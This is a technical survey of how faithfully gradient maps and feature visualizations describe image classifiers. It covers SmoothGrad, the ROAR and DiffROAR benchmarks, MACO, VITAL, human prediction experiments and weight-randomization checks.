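Srinivas and colleagues treat the sharpness of SmoothGrad maps as another form of the same phenomenon, because a SmoothGrad map is the gradient of a smoothed network. Their reported measurements don't test this, because none is a similarity score for a SmoothGrad map of a standard network. The networks they label "randomized smoothing" were trained on images with added noise, which changes the weights.

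Their theorem applies to any differentiable function, including one smoothed by SmoothGrad. To lower $\rho$, which is a fraction, SmoothGrad's averaging must remove a larger share of the off-manifold gradient than of the on-manifold gradient. In the two-pattern row, suppose that the smooth pattern $s$ runs along the manifold and the alternating pattern $h$ points off it. The standard classifier's gradient, $s+3h$, then has a fraction 0.9 of its squared length off the manifold. SmoothGrad doesn't change this fraction because the classifier is linear, while robust training with $1/\lambda=1$ lowers it to about 0.05.

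SmoothGrad would help if the off-manifold gradient consisted mainly of rapid fluctuations. This is plausible, because ordinary training does little to control the network's output away from natural images, but a steady dependence on fine patterns could produce the same off-manifold response. In the closest direct measurement, a comparison by Bansal and colleagues, averaging closed only part of the gap.

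### Removing the pixels that a map marks as important

A clear gradient map can still mark the wrong pixels. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tests for this with a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). ROAR ranks the pixels of every training and test image using a method such as SmoothGrad, replaces the highest-ranked ones with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. A better ranking removes more useful information, so the new network's accuracy is lower.

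Retraining is necessary because a network trained only on intact images does badly on images with missing pixels, whichever pixels are missing. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on such images reached 63.5%.

They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad with 15 noisy copies, and two variants. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradient of each copy before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. For comparison, they used a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which finds edges in the photograph without using the network. They also tried the reverse procedure, keeping only the highest-ranked pixels. The table gives the average accuracy of five new networks on photographs of birds (Birdsnap) and food (Food-101). On unaltered images, accuracy was 66.7%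 for birds and 84.5% for food.

| Ranking | Birds, top 90% removed | Birds, only top 10% kept | Food, top 90% removed | Food, only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1% | 37.2% | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Sobel filter | 44.3% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 69.1% |
| Plain gradient | 56.1% | 57.5% | 78.4% | 78.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0% | 64.6% | 83.1% | 83.3% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4% | 55.3% | 8.3% | 73.1% |
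| VarGrad | 9.2% | 55.0% | 15.7% | 74.2% |

SmoothGrad does worse than the plain gradient on the removal test, and both do worse than a random ranking of pixels. Removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranks highest hardly affects accuracy. Hooker and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad takes more computation than a single gradient without being more accurate.

The other columns suggest a more specific explanation. Keeping only SmoothGrad's top 10% of pixels also gives almost full accuracy, so the highest- and lowest-ranked pixels each contain nearly all the information a new network needs. Ranking by signed value could produce this result, because it puts the largest positive gradients at the top, the largest negative ones at the bottom and the unimportant pixels in the middle. Hooker and colleagues note that squaring a map makes the ranking depend only on magnitude, and that squaring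 the plain gradient moved it from worse than random to slightly better than random. Smilkov and colleagues display SmoothGrad maps as absolute values, which rank the pixels differently. The poor ROAR score therefore applies to the signed average and may not apply to the displayed picture.

The success of the squared variant also challenges the usual explanation of SmoothGrad. For any pixel, the average of the squared gradients is

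$$\mathbb{E}[M^2]=\big(\mathbb{E}[M]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(M).$$

The first term on the right is the square of the SmoothGrad value, and the second is VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues observed that the first term seems much smaller than the total for many images, which explains why the two variants perform similarly. The best-scoring maps therefore mostly show where the gradient fluctuates, and SmoothGrad averages these fluctuations away. The location of a fluctuation helps to find the object even if its direction is meaningless, as Smilkov and colleagues suspected. The two variants tended to remove whole objects from the photographs, but Hooker and colleagues could not explain why.

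A map can score well without describing the network. The Sobel filter uses no information from the network, yet it beats the plain gradient in the removal test. ROAR also measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. For example, a hole in the shape of a bird could reveal that the image contained a bird.

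### Standard and robust gradients compared

Hooker and colleagues did not compare standard networks with robust ones. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, did so with a modified test called DiffROAR. They rank pixels by the magnitude of the gradient, which avoids the problem with signs. They then train one new network on images that contain only the top $k$ percent of pixels and another on images that contain only the bottom $k$ percent:

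$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy}(\text{top }k\%)-\text{accuracy}(\text{bottom }k\%).$$

A positive value means pixels with large gradients carry more information about the label than those with small gradients. A random ranking gives zero on average.

For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet photographs grouped into ten classes, the value was negative whenever $k$ was below about 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. Robust ResNets gave positive values, and larger adversarial budgets during training raised them further. Shah and colleagues found a similar difference with three other architectures. At $k=20\%$, the standard DenseNet121, InceptionV3 and VGG11 scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, while their robust versions scored about 15. Gradients of the loss gave the same pattern on both sets of photographs,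 so the result doesn't depend on using raw class scores.

The standard networks did not always fail. A small fully connected network trained on photographs of house numbers had positive values at every level below 100%, though its robust versions had higher values. On pictures of clothing, a standard network of the same kind did no better than random for most values of $k$.

This is good evidence that robust training makes a plain gradient map better at locating useful pixels, but weaker evidence that a standard network's gradient misrepresents the network. In the two-pattern row, $s+3h$ describes the classifier exactly, but a few pixels are enough to determine how much of each pattern a row contains. New classifiers trained on the highest- or lowest-ranked pixels could therefore both reach 87% accuracy, and DiffROAR would be zero. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their test is uninformative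 when pixels are redundant in this way. However, redundancy alone doesn't explain a clearly negative DiffROAR.

The positions of the kept pixels may also matter. Robust gradients tend to follow the object, so the top pixels may form a recognizable outline regardless of their colours. Shah and colleagues got the same results on CIFAR-10 when they filled the removed areas with random noise instead of black, but an outline can remain visible against noise too. The bottom pixels would show the same outline in reverse, so the outline might affect both accuracies about equally.

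Clarity and faithfulness both rise as robust training increases from zero, but they may not keep rising together. The similarity score of Srinivas and colleagues peaked and then fell, while DiffROAR kept rising across the budgets Shah and colleagues tested. The two groups used different training settings, so their results do not show whether any network has a less clear but more faithful gradient than another. Shah and colleagues also applied DiffROAR only to unsmoothed gradients, so their results do not show whether SmoothGrad closes the gap in faithfulness between standard and robust networks.

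### MACO and the fixed strength of each wave

Researchers have mostly scored feature visualizations for clarity. The Fourier parameterization of Olah and colleagues works less well on newer networks, and Fel and colleagues traced part of the problem to fine detail. Its pictures for a vision transformer (ViT), a newer kind of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, contained much stronger fine waves than photographs do. Their method, MACO, prevents this by fixing the strength of every wave:

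$$x=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\odot e^{i\varphi}\big).$$

Here $r$ contains the average strength of each wave in ImageNet photographs. The search adjusts only the phases $\varphi$, which determine where the peaks of each wave fall. Fel and colleagues fixed the strengths and varied the phases because people recognize objects mainly from phase. Each of the 256 steps also adds a little noise and evaluates a random crop that covers about a quarter of the image on average.

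They scored 500 pictures for each of three networks and compared MACO with the Fourier parameterization. The plausibility score measures how far a picture is from photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. The FID compares the whole set of pictures with photographs, using the last layer of Inception v3. Lower scores are better for both. The transferability score is the accuracy of other classifiers on the pictures, averaged in the table over six classifiers.

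| Network | Plausibility, MACO / Fourier | FID, MACO / Fourier | Transferability, MACO / Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1473 / 1815 | 231 / 250 | 81% / 40% |
| ViT | 1097 / 1817 | 242 / 258 | 64% / 40% |
| ResNetV2 | 1248 / 1837 | 313 / 318 | 91% / 38% |

The prior could improve the first two scores by itself. Both are higher for pictures that resemble photographs, and MACO gives every picture the average wave strengths of photographs before the network has any influence. The prior can't produce the transferability score directly, because it uses the same strengths for every class. The information that lets another classifier recognize a shark must come from the phases, which the visualized network determines. But the prior can still raise transferability indirectly by removing fine patterns that only one network responds to, since a picture that showed such a pattern faithfully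 would transfer badly.

Fel and colleagues also removed parts of MACO one at a time for FlexiViT. Without the crops, the noise and a mask that hides unimportant areas, MACO's FID was 325, slightly worse than the Fourier method's 313 without its own transformations, and its plausibility score was only 4% better. Most of the improvement in realism therefore depended on the crops and noise, and the fixed strengths alone added little. Removing the crops and noise also raised the pictures' class score from about 5 to almost 12. The more realistic pictures activated the class much less, the same trade-off found with jitter.

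MACO fixes the strength of each wave, which limits what its pictures can reveal. In the two-pattern row, $h$ is the finest wave, so MACO would show it at its average strength in photographs whether the classifier gives it a weight of 3, 0.22 or zero. MACO's pictures for a standard network and a robust network would also have equally strong fine detail, so any difference in how much the networks depend on that detail could appear only in how the waves are arranged. Fel and colleagues concede that an image may need unnatural wave strengths to show a misleading feature the network uses, and that such an image could score worse on their measures.

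### VITAL and the use of reference photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses more information from photographs and does not maximize the activation. For a class picture, VITAL runs 50 training photographs of the class through the network. For each channel in several layers, it sorts the activations from all positions in a photograph by size and averages the sorted lists across photographs. It then adjusts the picture until the picture's sorted lists match these averages. A picture that repeats a dog's face twenty times would produce too many strong activations, so the method avoids such repetition. But the sorted lists don't record where each activation occurred, and Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

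For an inner neuron, the reference images are the photograph patches that activate it most strongly. VITAL also weights each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much that activation contributes to the neuron. Without this step, the picture for a neuron that responds to a bird's beak might include grass, because beaks and grass often appear together.

VITAL's clarity scores are far higher than those of earlier methods. ResNet50 classified 99.9% of VITAL's class pictures correctly, compared with 29.4% of MACO's. A separate CLIP model recognized 66.6% of VITAL's pictures, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. For one of the vision transformers, CLIP recognized VITAL's pictures more often than real photographs, 68.2% compared with 64.8%.

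Görgün and colleagues' scores for MACO are hard to reconcile with those of Fel and colleagues, who found that six other classifiers recognized between 82% and 97% of MACO's ResNetV2 pictures. Görgün and colleagues used a different version of ResNet, smaller pictures and a different optimizer, and such choices can evidently change a method's score a great deal.

VITAL's scores are also harder to credit to the network. MACO's average strengths contain no information about any particular class, but VITAL copies activation statistics from 50 photographs of tigers, so it might produce a recognizable tiger even if the network classified tigers by something else. The high CLIP score therefore doesn't distinguish what the network uses from what the photographs supplied. The FID has a more direct problem because it compares activation statistics, which VITAL optimizes the picture to match. Görgün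 and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is aligned with their objective.

A test on 90 inner neurons comes closer to measuring faithfulness because it compares how strongly each neuron responds to its pictures with how strongly it responds to the 50 photographs that activate it most. A score of 0.5 means that neither set tends to produce stronger responses. VITAL scored 0.56, the Fourier method 0.31 and MACO 0.26. VITAL's pictures thus activated the neurons about as strongly as those photographs, even though VITAL doesn't maximize activation. However, the test doesn't show which parts of a picture caused the response.

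Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to rate how well pictures matched a class name, to rate how well pictures of inner neurons matched the photograph patches that activate them, and to describe class pictures in their own words. VITAL did best in all three tasks. In the third, the typical description of a VITAL picture was closer in meaning to the class name than with the other methods, by more than 0.2 on the similarity measure used. The first and third tasks measure legibility. The second compares the pictures with the kind of image that VITAL uses as a reference, so it favours VITAL and can't independently confirm that the pictures are faithful.

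All the networks that Görgün and colleagues visualized were standard, so their scores don't show how a robust network would compare. In one example, though, they describe a trade-off between human interpretability and faithfulness to the network's reasoning. VITAL's picture for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, includes the stem when relevance weighting is left out. With the weighting, the picture focuses more on the cap and the colour of the spores, which they think the network uses to identify the class. They left the weighting out for their main class pictures.

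## Experiments with human viewers

Participants in Görgün and colleagues' study could describe VITAL's class pictures well, which shows that the pictures are legible. Testing faithfulness requires a different task, in which a viewer studies a picture of a unit and then predicts how the unit will respond to other images. If the picture misrepresents the unit, the predictions should be poor, even if the viewer easily recognizes what the picture shows. Several groups have run such tests on feature visualizations, but not on SmoothGrad maps.

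### Choosing the photograph that activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) describe their experiments in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* as the first to measure how well people can predict activations inside a network. They showed participants two photographs, one that activates a GoogLeNet channel very strongly and one that activates it very weakly. Participants had to choose the strongly activating photograph, and guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

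Participants saw reference images for the channel to help them choose. In some trials these were feature visualizations made with the regularized method of Olah and colleagues, and in others they were ImageNet photographs that produced extreme activations. The first experiment had 10 participants and the second had 23.

| Reference images | Score with feature visualizations | Score with photographs |
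|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One strongest, second experiment | 64% | 73% |

Without any reference images, participants scored close to chance, so the regularized pictures do contain information about a standard network. If a participant either knows the answer or guesses with a 50% chance of being right, a score of $p$ means knowing the answer in a fraction $2p-1$ of the trials. By that measure, participants in the first experiment knew the answer 64% of the time with feature visualizations and 84% of the time with photographs. In the second experiment, they knew it only 44% of the time with feature visualizations.

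Participants were also faster and more confident with photographs. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference to their scores.

Borowski and colleagues also compared randomly selected channels with channels picked, mostly by Olah and colleagues, for their interpretable visualizations. Participants scored slightly higher on the picked channels, but the difference was not significant. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result gives little support to the common practice of judging a visualization by how interpretable it looks. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and could not explain how the participants had done it.

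Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage as references, because the two images in the question are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explaining a network mostly means explaining how it behaves on natural images. That is a good answer if the aim is faithfulness on ordinary inputs.

But photographs may also help participants for the wrong reason. Suppose a channel responds to feathers. The reference photographs will probably all show birds, so a participant can pick the bird in the next pair without learning that the feathers matter. A feature visualization is supposed to separate the feathers from the rest of the bird, but doing so adds little to participants' scores on this task.

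### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed participants two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel. Each copy had a square of 90 by 90 pixels covering a different place. In one copy, the square was where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it lowered it least. Participants were asked to choose the copy that still activated the channel more. Because both copies show the same object, such as a bird, recognizing the object is not enough to choose correctly.

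The experiment involved 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers. Guessing would again give a score of 50%, but crowd workers without references scored 60%, perhaps because covering the main object often matters most. With feature visualizations, they scored about 67%. By the same know-or-guess calculation, the pictures raised the share of answers that people knew from 20% to 34%.

Other references worked about as well, with scores of 66% to 67%. These were photographs, a mixture of photographs and feature visualizations, and photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch.

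The advantage of photographs disappeared in this task. The use of crowd workers probably doesn't explain this, because photographs still did better when Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the earlier task with crowd workers. Some of the 92% that Borowski and colleagues measured may therefore have come from matching whole scenes. This does little to support feature visualizations, since they were no better than photographs even when the task called for exactly what they are meant to provide.

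Blurred photographs show people which patch matters, but people given them as references still failed about a third of the time. This suggests that the pictures are not the only problem. Some channels may respond to something that a person can't work out from nine examples of any kind.

### A robust network among nine models

Both of those studies used a standard GoogLeNet. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first task for nine models, including a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one. It tested 84 randomly selected units from each model, and 30 people judged each unit with each kind of reference. Over 1,900 people took part.

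They made feature visualizations for seven of the nine models, leaving out the two vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted method for them. They adapted the code of Olah and colleagues, whose method includes jitter and rotation. Settings that suit GoogLeNet worked badly on other models, so they set the number of steps and the variety of the pictures automatically for each unit. They also required the pictures to activate the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset, so a low score can't mean that the search failed to find a strong activation.

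With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for all nine models, and most of the differences between models were not significant. With feature visualizations, people scored significantly higher for the robust ResNet-50 than for the standard one. They also scored higher for the robust network than for every other model except GoogLeNet. Photographs helped far more than feature visualizations, even for the robust network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel plot each model's scores without printing the values, but they published the individual responses as a dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023).

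This is much closer to a fair comparison than Engstrom and colleagues' side-by-side pictures. The two ResNet-50s share an architecture and a visualization method, and the experiment measures people's predictions instead of relying on the researchers' impressions. Jitter and the other priors did not make the standard network's pictures as useful as the robust network's. Since people did about equally well on the two networks with photographs, the robust network's advantage probably comes from its pictures rather than from units that are simpler to understand.

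The result for GoogLeNet is more favorable to priors, because the robust ResNet-50 did not significantly outperform this standard network. Researchers had spent years adjusting feature visualization to suit GoogLeNet, so a prior tuned to one architecture may achieve much of what robust training does. But the finding could also reflect which units people saw. GoogLeNet's units came only from the last layer of each block, while those of the other convolutional networks came from many kinds of layer.

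Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel conclude that none of the training schemes they tested makes individual units easier to interpret. Their results with photographs support this, but their results with feature visualizations suggest that robust training does help, at least when people see only synthetic pictures. They did not test pictures made without priors, so the experiment can't show how much jitter contributes for either network.

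### Less extreme photographs

All of these scores come from questions whose photographs activate the unit about as strongly or as weakly as any photograph can. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel also tried a slightly harder version for the standard ResNet-50 and a CLIP ResNet-50. They kept the same reference images but took the strongly activating photograph from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations and the weakly activating one from the 1st percentile.

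In the harder version, scores with feature visualizations fell almost to chance and scores with photographs also fell sharply, even though a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99 out of 100 others do. A picture of what activates a unit most seems to tell people very little about what activates it strongly in more typical cases. This seriously limits the picture's faithfulness. The harder version did not include the robust ResNet-50, so it doesn't show whether scores with that network's pictures would fall less.

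The pictures could still be accurate if a unit responded to one thing at its highest activations and something else at slightly lower ones. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel checked for this by plotting the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units. Each plot had a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of photographs at the top. This is evidence against the idea but doesn't rule it out, because photographs of different things can together form a smooth curve.

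Participants also reported how confident they were in each answer. With photographs, confident answers were more often right for almost all the models, but with feature visualizations this was true for at most two. So a viewer who feels sure they have understood a feature visualization is not much more likely to be right. This matters for tuning visualizations by eye, because the person doing the tuning relies on the same feeling.

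In another experiment, Klein and Brendel had participants match feature visualizations with sets of photographs. They also reached a negative conclusion, which they reported in *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*.

### Predicting the scores without people

Experiments like these are too expensive to run on whole networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

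*Measuring Per-unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* introduces an automatic substitute, the Machine Interpretability Score, which uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look to people. Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, a companion page with interactive plots, shows that the score correlates strongly with the human results and reproduces their ranking of the models. The researchers also tested the score's predictions in a new experiment with people, then calculated it for more than 70 million units in 835 models.

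More accurate models tended to have lower scores, and the same trade-off appeared while models were training. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had seen a similar decline with feature visualizations. This offers another possible explanation for the robust ResNet-50's advantage. Robust training usually lowers accuracy, so some of the advantage might come from whatever makes less accurate models easier to interpret, rather than from robustness itself. Comparing the robust network with a standard one of equal accuracy would help separate the two effects.

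If the similarity measure DreamSim can predict people's scores, they may mostly be choosing the photograph that looks more like the references. That is a reasonable way to predict a response, but it can work even if they don't know which part of the image matters. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than success in the occlusion task would be.

Other automatic measures come closer to measuring legibility. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes a "clarity" measure of how easily people can see the common theme in a set of examples, and a "polysemanticity" measure of whether the examples have several distinct meanings. User studies compared these measures with human perception. Such measures could help find units worth visualizing, but a clear theme among the examples doesn't show that a synthetic picture of the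 unit is accurate.

### Images that a network can't tell apart

Whether people can recognize the object in an image can also be evidence about a network, provided that the image comes from the network without help from a prior. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) uses model metamers, which are images synthesized to produce the same activations as a particular photograph but with different pixels. If people can't recognize the object in a metamer, the network has ignored differences that matter to people. Feather and colleagues found that artificial and biological networks differ in what they ignore. Engstrom and colleagues' experiment with matched activations used the same idea.

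The two-pattern row shows how a prior can undermine such a test. Suppose a typical row from one class contains 1 unit of the smooth wave and 0.1 of the alternating pattern. The standard classifier gives the wave a weight of 1 and the alternating pattern a weight of 3, so the row's score is 1.3. Plain gradient steps that start from a blank row and stop at the same score produce 0.13 of the wave and 0.39 of the alternating pattern, so the wave has almost disappeared. For the robust classifier with $1/\lambda=1$, the same procedure produces 0.98 of the wave and 0.21 of the alternating pattern, which looks much like the original.

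A strong smoothness penalty changes the standard classifier's result to about 1.3 of the wave and almost none of the alternating pattern. This clean row also scores 1.3, so it is a true metamer. In a real network, a strong penalty can prevent the activations from matching, so the match must be checked. This image would pass, even though the classifier still gives the alternating pattern three times the weight of the wave. A recognizable metamer made with a prior shows only that such an image can produce matching activations, while one made without a prior shows what the network's own gradient leads to.

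### Small changes that people notice

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports that small perturbations to a photograph, generated using robust networks, can strongly and precisely change the category people perceive. Perturbations from standard networks did not have this effect. The "wormholes" are short routes from an image of one category to an image that people place in another.

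The evidence here is what people see in an altered photograph, and they don't have to predict any activation. This evidence shows that a robust network's gradient can point to features that people use, not just to patterns that look meaningful when the gradient is displayed as an image.

Gaziv and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on how easily small changes to an image can alter human perception, because the networks are imperfect models of the brain. They don't claim that robust networks find every such change, or that every change found this way works on people.

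The comparison between robust and standard networks could be extended to test smoothing directly. Researchers could alter images along a standard network's smoothed gradient, keep the total change as small as with the robust network, and measure whether people's answers change as much. If they did, smoothing would have recovered a direction that affects human vision without retraining the network.

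## Tests in which the right answer is known

When viewers fail to predict a unit's response, researchers can't tell whether the problem is the picture or the unit, because nobody knows what the unit responds to. ROAR has a similar weakness, because it trains a new network that may use different pixels from the original. Researchers can avoid this problem by designing tests in which they already know something a faithful picture must show. For example, a network with random weights has learned nothing about gazelles, so a gazelle in its picture must come from something other than what the network has learned.

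### Gradient maps from networks with random weights

Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 with random numbers, one block at a time in 17 stages, starting from the output. At each stage they made new maps for the same photographs and compared them with those from the trained network. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even after every weight was random. On an X-ray from a contest to predict children's ages from their bones, the guided backpropagation maps from a trained network and a random one were virtually indistinguishable.

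Integrated Gradients gave a less clear result. Randomizing the top layers scrambled the signs of the map almost immediately, but the outline of the bird remained visible through several more stages of randomization. This method multiplies the gradient by the photograph, so the outline can survive even when the gradient is random. Displaying absolute values hides the signs, the part of the map that depends most on what the network has learned.

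In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing with shuffled labels. The networks memorized over 95% of the training labels but could only guess on new images. Their SmoothGrad and plain gradient maps differed substantially from those of normally trained networks, so SmoothGrad's clarity doesn't come entirely from the photograph. Summarizing both tests, Adebayo and colleagues list the plain gradient and Grad-CAM as passing and guided backpropagation as failing, but they don't place SmoothGrad in either group.

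They also give a simple example in which a random network produces outlines. The network slides one random filter $w$ of 3 by 3 pixels across the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby units are active. In an area of uniform brightness, they are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge, only some are active, so the edge shows up in the map even though the filter is untrained.

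SmoothGrad changes this map in a way that we can calculate. Averaging over noisy copies replaces each unit's on-or-off state with the probability that it is on,

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(w*x)_{ij}}{\sigma\|w\|}\right),$$

where $(w*x)_{ij}$ is the filter's response at that position. Suppose the filter's weights add up to 0.5, its length is 1 and $\sigma=0.15$. The plain gradient is 0.5 in every uniform area, whatever its brightness. The SmoothGrad value is 0.32 where the brightness is 0.1 and 0.50 where it is 0.9. Smoothing has added a faint copy of the photograph's light and dark areas to the map. The map still correctly describes the smoothed function, but a viewer could easily mistake the copy for something the filter had learned.

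### Methods that copy the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why guided backpropagation barely depends on the weights. They consider a network with many random filters, followed by random positive and negative output weights. Let $y$ be a small patch of the photograph and $c$ the standard deviation of the filter weights. A filter is active only when $w^\top y$ is positive, so the active filters all point slightly towards the patch. Counting each inactive filter as zero, the average is

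$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}(w^\top y>0)\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}.$$

Guided backpropagation keeps only the filters with positive output weights, and their sum looks like the patch. Repeating this across the image approximately recovers the photograph. The plain gradient also includes the filters with negative output weights, which cancel the patch and leave only noise. By the same argument, SmoothGrad shouldn't recover the photograph from this network, because averaging gradients keeps the filters with negative weights too.

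The experiments agree with the theory. Guided backpropagation on a random network with 256 filters showed a recognizable tabby cat, while the plain gradient was noise. In a random VGG-16, guided backpropagation reproduced the fine detail of the photograph. It failed in a network with 4,096 hidden units, each connected to every pixel, because that is too few units to recover an image of that size.

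Training removes some patches, such as those without edges, from the copy of the image that guided backpropagation produces, but it doesn't make the map depend much on the class. Nie and colleagues compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The plain gradient maps changed much more between classes than the guided backpropagation maps did. They also made an adversarial image of a panda that VGG-16 classified as a busby, a kind of fur hat. This changed the gradient map greatly but hardly changed the guided backpropagation map.

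Bansal and colleagues found that guided backpropagation made a standard network's map more similar to a robust network's plain gradient. The two can look alike even if the networks have nothing in common, because robust gradients tend to follow the edges of objects and guided backpropagation copies edges from the photograph.

### What the random-weight check can miss

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes the check because the result depends on the images used. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that highlight the object. The paper therefore uses images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good map should highlight only the object that determines the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation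 passed, so this version of the test gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

These results are compatible with Nie and colleagues' theory. The trained weights can determine which parts of the photograph guided backpropagation copies, but the detail in those parts still comes from the photograph. So the map may correctly show where the network responds but reveal little about what it responds to there.

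The check also can't detect when a method leaves something out. In the two-pattern row, jitter produces a clean wave from the trained classifier and a different smooth pattern from a classifier with random weights. Jitter passes because its picture changes with the weights, but the picture leaves out the alternating pattern that the trained classifier uses most. Failing the check is strong evidence against a method, but we can infer little from a pass about whether the picture is complete.

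Researchers still use the weight-randomization check, which shows only whether the maps depend on the weights, and they sometimes conclude too much from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed a great deal under this check and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model uses.

### Running the same prior on an untrained network

The matching test for feature visualization applies the same jitter, penalties and Fourier variables to an untrained network. If the resulting picture still contained a dog's face, the face would have to come from the prior or the architecture. If it contained only smooth blobs, the face in the trained network's picture would be better evidence of what that network had learned.

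*A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) describes successful visualizations and textures from a VGG network with random weights. It concludes that if an untrained network produces similar pictures, they show the effect of the architecture and not the training. The textures were made by matching activation statistics, which VITAL also does, so VITAL might produce recognizable pictures from an untrained network too. Testing this would be a quick way to find out how much VITAL's reference photographs contribute.

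*Feature Accentuation* (2024) comes closer to testing the usual priors. Its method starts from a photograph $x_0$ and searches for

$$\arg\max_x\;\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[a_i(\tau(x))-\lambda\,\|f_\ell(\tau(x))-f_\ell(\tau(x_0))\|\Big],$$

where $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise and $f_\ell$ gives the activations of a chosen layer, usually an early one. The penalty keeps the new image similar to the photograph as the network processes it. The search also uses the Fourier parameterization.

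The test altered a photograph of a junco, a small bird, to increase the scores of the four classes that the trained network ranked highest. With trained weights, the bird took on features of each class. With some layers randomized, it changed towards seemingly random targets, and with more, it stopped changing. The Fourier variables, crops and noise evidently could not produce the right features without the trained weights.

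However, every search started from a real bird, so even the fully random network's picture was clear. Only the changes to the photograph are evidence about the network. The test used $\lambda=0.1$ throughout, although *Feature Accentuation* found that different networks need different values, so the random networks may have left the bird unchanged only because the penalty was too strong for them. The pictures also show only one photograph, and nobody measured the changes. A test that started from noise, with $\lambda$ adjusted for each network, would show more about what these priors can produce by themselves.

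### Whether visualizations activate the usual units

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a picture activates the network in the same way as photographs do, which a random-weight check doesn't test. They used Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet) and made class pictures with the method of Olah and colleagues. Because the pictures were made for class scores, the researchers knew what each one should represent. A picture for "cat" should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats, at least in the layers that respond to parts such as paws.

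For each layer, they ranked the activations by size and measured how well the rankings from two images agreed. Let $\rho_{\text{same}}$ be the average agreement between photographs of the same class, $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ the agreement between photographs of different classes, and $\rho_{\text{vis}}$ the agreement between a class picture and photographs of its class. The normalized score is

$$\frac{\rho_{\text{vis}}-\rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}}-\rho_{\text{diff}}}.$$

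A score of 1 means the picture is as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs are to each other, and a score of 0 means it is no more similar to them than a photograph of something else is.

The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, a picture of a cat produced activations about as different from a cat photograph's as a picture of a pizza or an airplane would. The score rose in the last third, but similar activations there can still result from different computations in earlier layers. Other measures of similarity gave the same result.

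Very early layers are weak evidence because they respond to edges and colours, which may differ even when a picture is faithful. For example, a faithful picture of a cat may leave out the sofa that appears in most cat photographs. Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level features may differ, but argue that a faithful picture should match photographs in the layers that respond to object parts. Their result counts against the regularized pictures because smoothing and jitter made the images legible without making the network process them like photographs.

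Altering a network to give false pictures, as in the donut example, barely lowers its accuracy. But the activation check matters more for everyday use because it revealed a mismatch in an unaltered network.

*Feature Accentuation* repeats the check on the same architecture. Ordinary feature visualizations again did poorly, but images that started from photographs did much better. With a moderate penalty, these images were more similar to photographs of their class than those photographs were to each other. The comparison used 1,751 images from 50 classes and excluded each image's own source photograph.

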